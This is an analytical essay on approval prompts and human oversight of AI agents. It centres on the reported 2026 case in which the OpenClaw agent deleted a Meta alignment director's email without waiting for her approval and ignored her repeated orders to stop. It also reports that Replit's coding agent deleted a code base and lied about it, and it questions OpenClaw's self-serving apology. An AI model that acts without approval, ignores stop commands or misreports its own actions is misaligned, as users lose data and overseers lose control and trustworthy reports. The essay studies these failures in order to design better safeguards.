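This evidence doesn't show when an explanation should come. The learners in Kizilcec's study read theirs along with the bad news, when it could change only how they felt about the grade. An explanation before approval can change the decision itself. If the user approves despite a warning in the request and the harm occurs, they at least know that it was foreseeable and that they were warned. They may regret the choice but have more reason to read the next warning. This seems a good argument for explaining early, but it still needs to be tested by comparing early and late explanations.

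### The agent that deleted a safety researcher's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted about an agent that began deleting her email after she had told it to wait for approval. The agent was OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for instructions. The account comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists the deletion as something the agent "reportedly" did.

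Yue had used OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". A language model can take in only so much text at once, and the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In compaction, the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. According to Yue, her instruction got lost in the process.

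Yue's phone showed commands that the agent was already running, with no approval prompt. Willison (2026) reproduces a description of her screenshot, which says that some of the commands had comments in plain English. One comment described a "nuclear option" of moving everything older than 15 February to the trash, except messages on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals. The agent kept running commands, so she ran to her computer and shut down the processes there.

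The agent may have had a stop command that Yue didn't find. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her the software responds to a plain "stop". Each of her messages contained more than that one word.

Afterwards, Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction to wait. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes its reply as "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent admitted trashing and archiving hundreds of emails without showing her a plan, apologised, and said it had saved a permanent rule to get explicit approval first.

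That answer is hard to reconcile with Yue's explanation, because the agent couldn't have remembered the instruction if compaction had removed it. But Yue's question restated the instruction, so the agent may have just agreed with what she had told it. The summary may also have kept a less precise version of the instruction, which is roughly how Tom's Hardware explains the failure. Yue was not sure of the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and may have missed one.

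This is the position described in the third step, where a person looks back at a failure and can't fully explain it. OpenClaw's documentation included a warning that the software summarises older conversation, and users had reported losing context that way. Commenters thought it obvious that an instruction in the chat would eventually disappear. But the commenters were judging after the result, and hindsight bias makes an event seem more foreseeable once it has happened. Yue, a specialist in AI safety, blamed her mistake on overconfidence after weeks of success.

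Her record of success was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The test inbox had apparently never been large enough to cause the problem, so she could learn very little from weeks of good behaviour about what would happen when compaction began. In the illustration with 99 safe actions, this corresponds to a hundredth action of a different kind.

### A missing checkpoint or an uninformative one

The first step of the argument doesn't fit this case, because Yue never approved the deletions. She had asked for a checkpoint, but the agent didn't stop for it. At an uninformative checkpoint, the agent does stop, but the user can't tell what they are approving.

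A better display would have done little for Yue. The comments on the commands were clearer than most approval prompts, and within about a minute she knew she wanted the agent to stop, but she couldn't control it. The user who approves `make clean` does have control, because the agent will wait as long as they like, but the prompt omits the fact they need to understand the decision.

The remedies differ too. A missing checkpoint calls for something outside the language model that can hold an action back. Yan opens with Yue's case as an example of an instruction that wasn't enforced, and built software to enforce such limits. Every action the agent takes with a tool must pass through this software, which applies the user's rules even if the agent has forgotten them. If no rule covers an action, or the software can't reliably identify the kind of tool involved, it prompts the user.

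OpenClaw's own repair, a rule in the agent's memory file, was weaker. Tom's Hardware explains that such a rule survives compaction, which addresses the cause Yue suspected. But the rule is still text that a language model may not follow. If the agent had remembered the first instruction and broken it anyway, as it claimed, a second copy would be little protection.

Enforcing the pause can still leave the user with a prompt that doesn't explain the action. Yan's software sorts tools by their names and descriptions, not by the details of each action. On 100 tools new to it, its label for the main kind of action matched human judgement 90% of the time. But Yue's agent searched and deleted emails through typed commands. If a single general tool runs all such commands, sorting tools won't separate a search from a mass deletion. The user might then get the same prompt for both, and would soon be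 approving prompts without knowing which emails would be deleted. To be useful, the prompt would also have to list the messages, or at least count them, and state whether the user could recover them.

Even the size of the loss is uncertain. The agent reported hundreds of emails, some of them only archived, but a later account on stage at a conference in Barcelona described the loss as an entire inbox.

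### Who takes the blame

The person nearest to a failure often gets the blame for it, even if they had little power to prevent it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, operators had to respond to automated systems that had left them with a poor picture of what was happening.

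Approval prompts make it easy to blame users for effects they weren't told about. After `make clean` deletes `src/`, the log records that the user allowed the command, but not that the prompt didn't mention `src/`. A manager or a software company can cite the click as consent, although the user approved the command's text and not its effect. Amazon responded to its outages in early 2026 partly by blaming an engineer who had followed an agent's inaccurate advice.

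A bad outcome can also leave nobody accountable. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a talk at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona by Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California. Crawford used Yue's case to ask how people could safely delegate to agents. By accountability laundering, she means that a company avoids responsibility by claiming that the algorithm did it. This puts the blame on software, which can't be held accountable, whereas Elish describes blame falling on a person who had too little control. In both cases, the people who designed the system avoid blame.

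Yue's case shows some of the first pattern. She called the incident a "rookie mistake", and much of the public reaction mocked her for it. She had more say than Elish's operators, because she chose to connect an experimental agent to her real inbox even though its creator had warned that it was unfinished. But she had also told the agent to get her approval before any action, and she repeatedly tried to stop it. The agent ignored both, which is a fault in the tool even if it was rash to use it.

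Elish's case histories show how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often that happens to people who approve an agent's actions. Nobody seems to have measured whether being blamed makes these people trust later requests less, though that would be a reasonable response. If a prompt rarely helps users avoid harm but reliably records them as responsible, they may come to see it as protection for the company.

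Crawford wants full transparency and an audit of the whole chain of an agent's actions, to show what went wrong and who was responsible. Such a record would help with trust as well as blame. In Yue's case, it could have shown whether her instruction was still in the summary after compaction, which the agent's apology could not. For an approval, the record would need to include what the prompt displayed at the time, so that an investigator could establish what the user could have known as well as what they allowed.

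### Explanations that restore too much trust

A good explanation of a failure can restore trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. Dzindolet and colleagues found that knowing why the aid might err increased people's trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted". The explanation made the errors understandable but no less frequent. Explanations given at the moment of decision can similarly lead people to accept wrong advice.

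Kizilcec's procedural message raises the same doubt. It told learners that the adjustment used "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few of them could have checked. It also described the adjustment as a correction for bias, and Kizilcec notes that this favourable description may have been necessary to win people over. Earlier research had found that such adjustments made peer grades more accurate, so the reassurance was probably sound, but a similar message about a worse procedure might have won just as much trust.

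An agent's own account of a failure is even less reliable. OpenClaw's reply contained a confession, an apology and a promise, which people usually want to hear, but its claim to have remembered the instruction contradicts the most likely explanation of the failure. Windows Central also describes a 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's code base and then lied about it. Shaw and colleagues' finding that excuses work better than justifications is a concern here, because a developer could train an agent to produce convincing excuses whether or not they were true.

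The calculation with the careful and careless agents suggests that a piece of information should change the user's trust only if one kind of agent is more likely to produce it than the other. Either kind can apologise, so an apology should leave the chance of carelessness at 83%. A log showing that the agent never opened the Makefile should affect that estimate, as long as the log comes from software that the agent can't edit. So should a change that the user can check, such as a new block on deleting any folder that holds source code.

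Experimenters could apply the test by giving the same explanation to users of a reliable agent and an unreliable one. If trust rises equally for both, the explanation is only reassuring people. A good explanation would widen the difference in trust between the two agents, even if average trust fell. That difference would also be a better target for companies than user satisfaction, since people who trust a bad agent may be satisfied until it fails again.

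Users can sometimes run a check themselves. Yue could have copied a few thousand old messages into a test account, enough to trigger compaction, and seen whether the agent still waited for her approval. A few successful runs wouldn't have proved the agent safe, but they would have covered the condition her first test left out. If the agent had failed, she would have lost only the copies.
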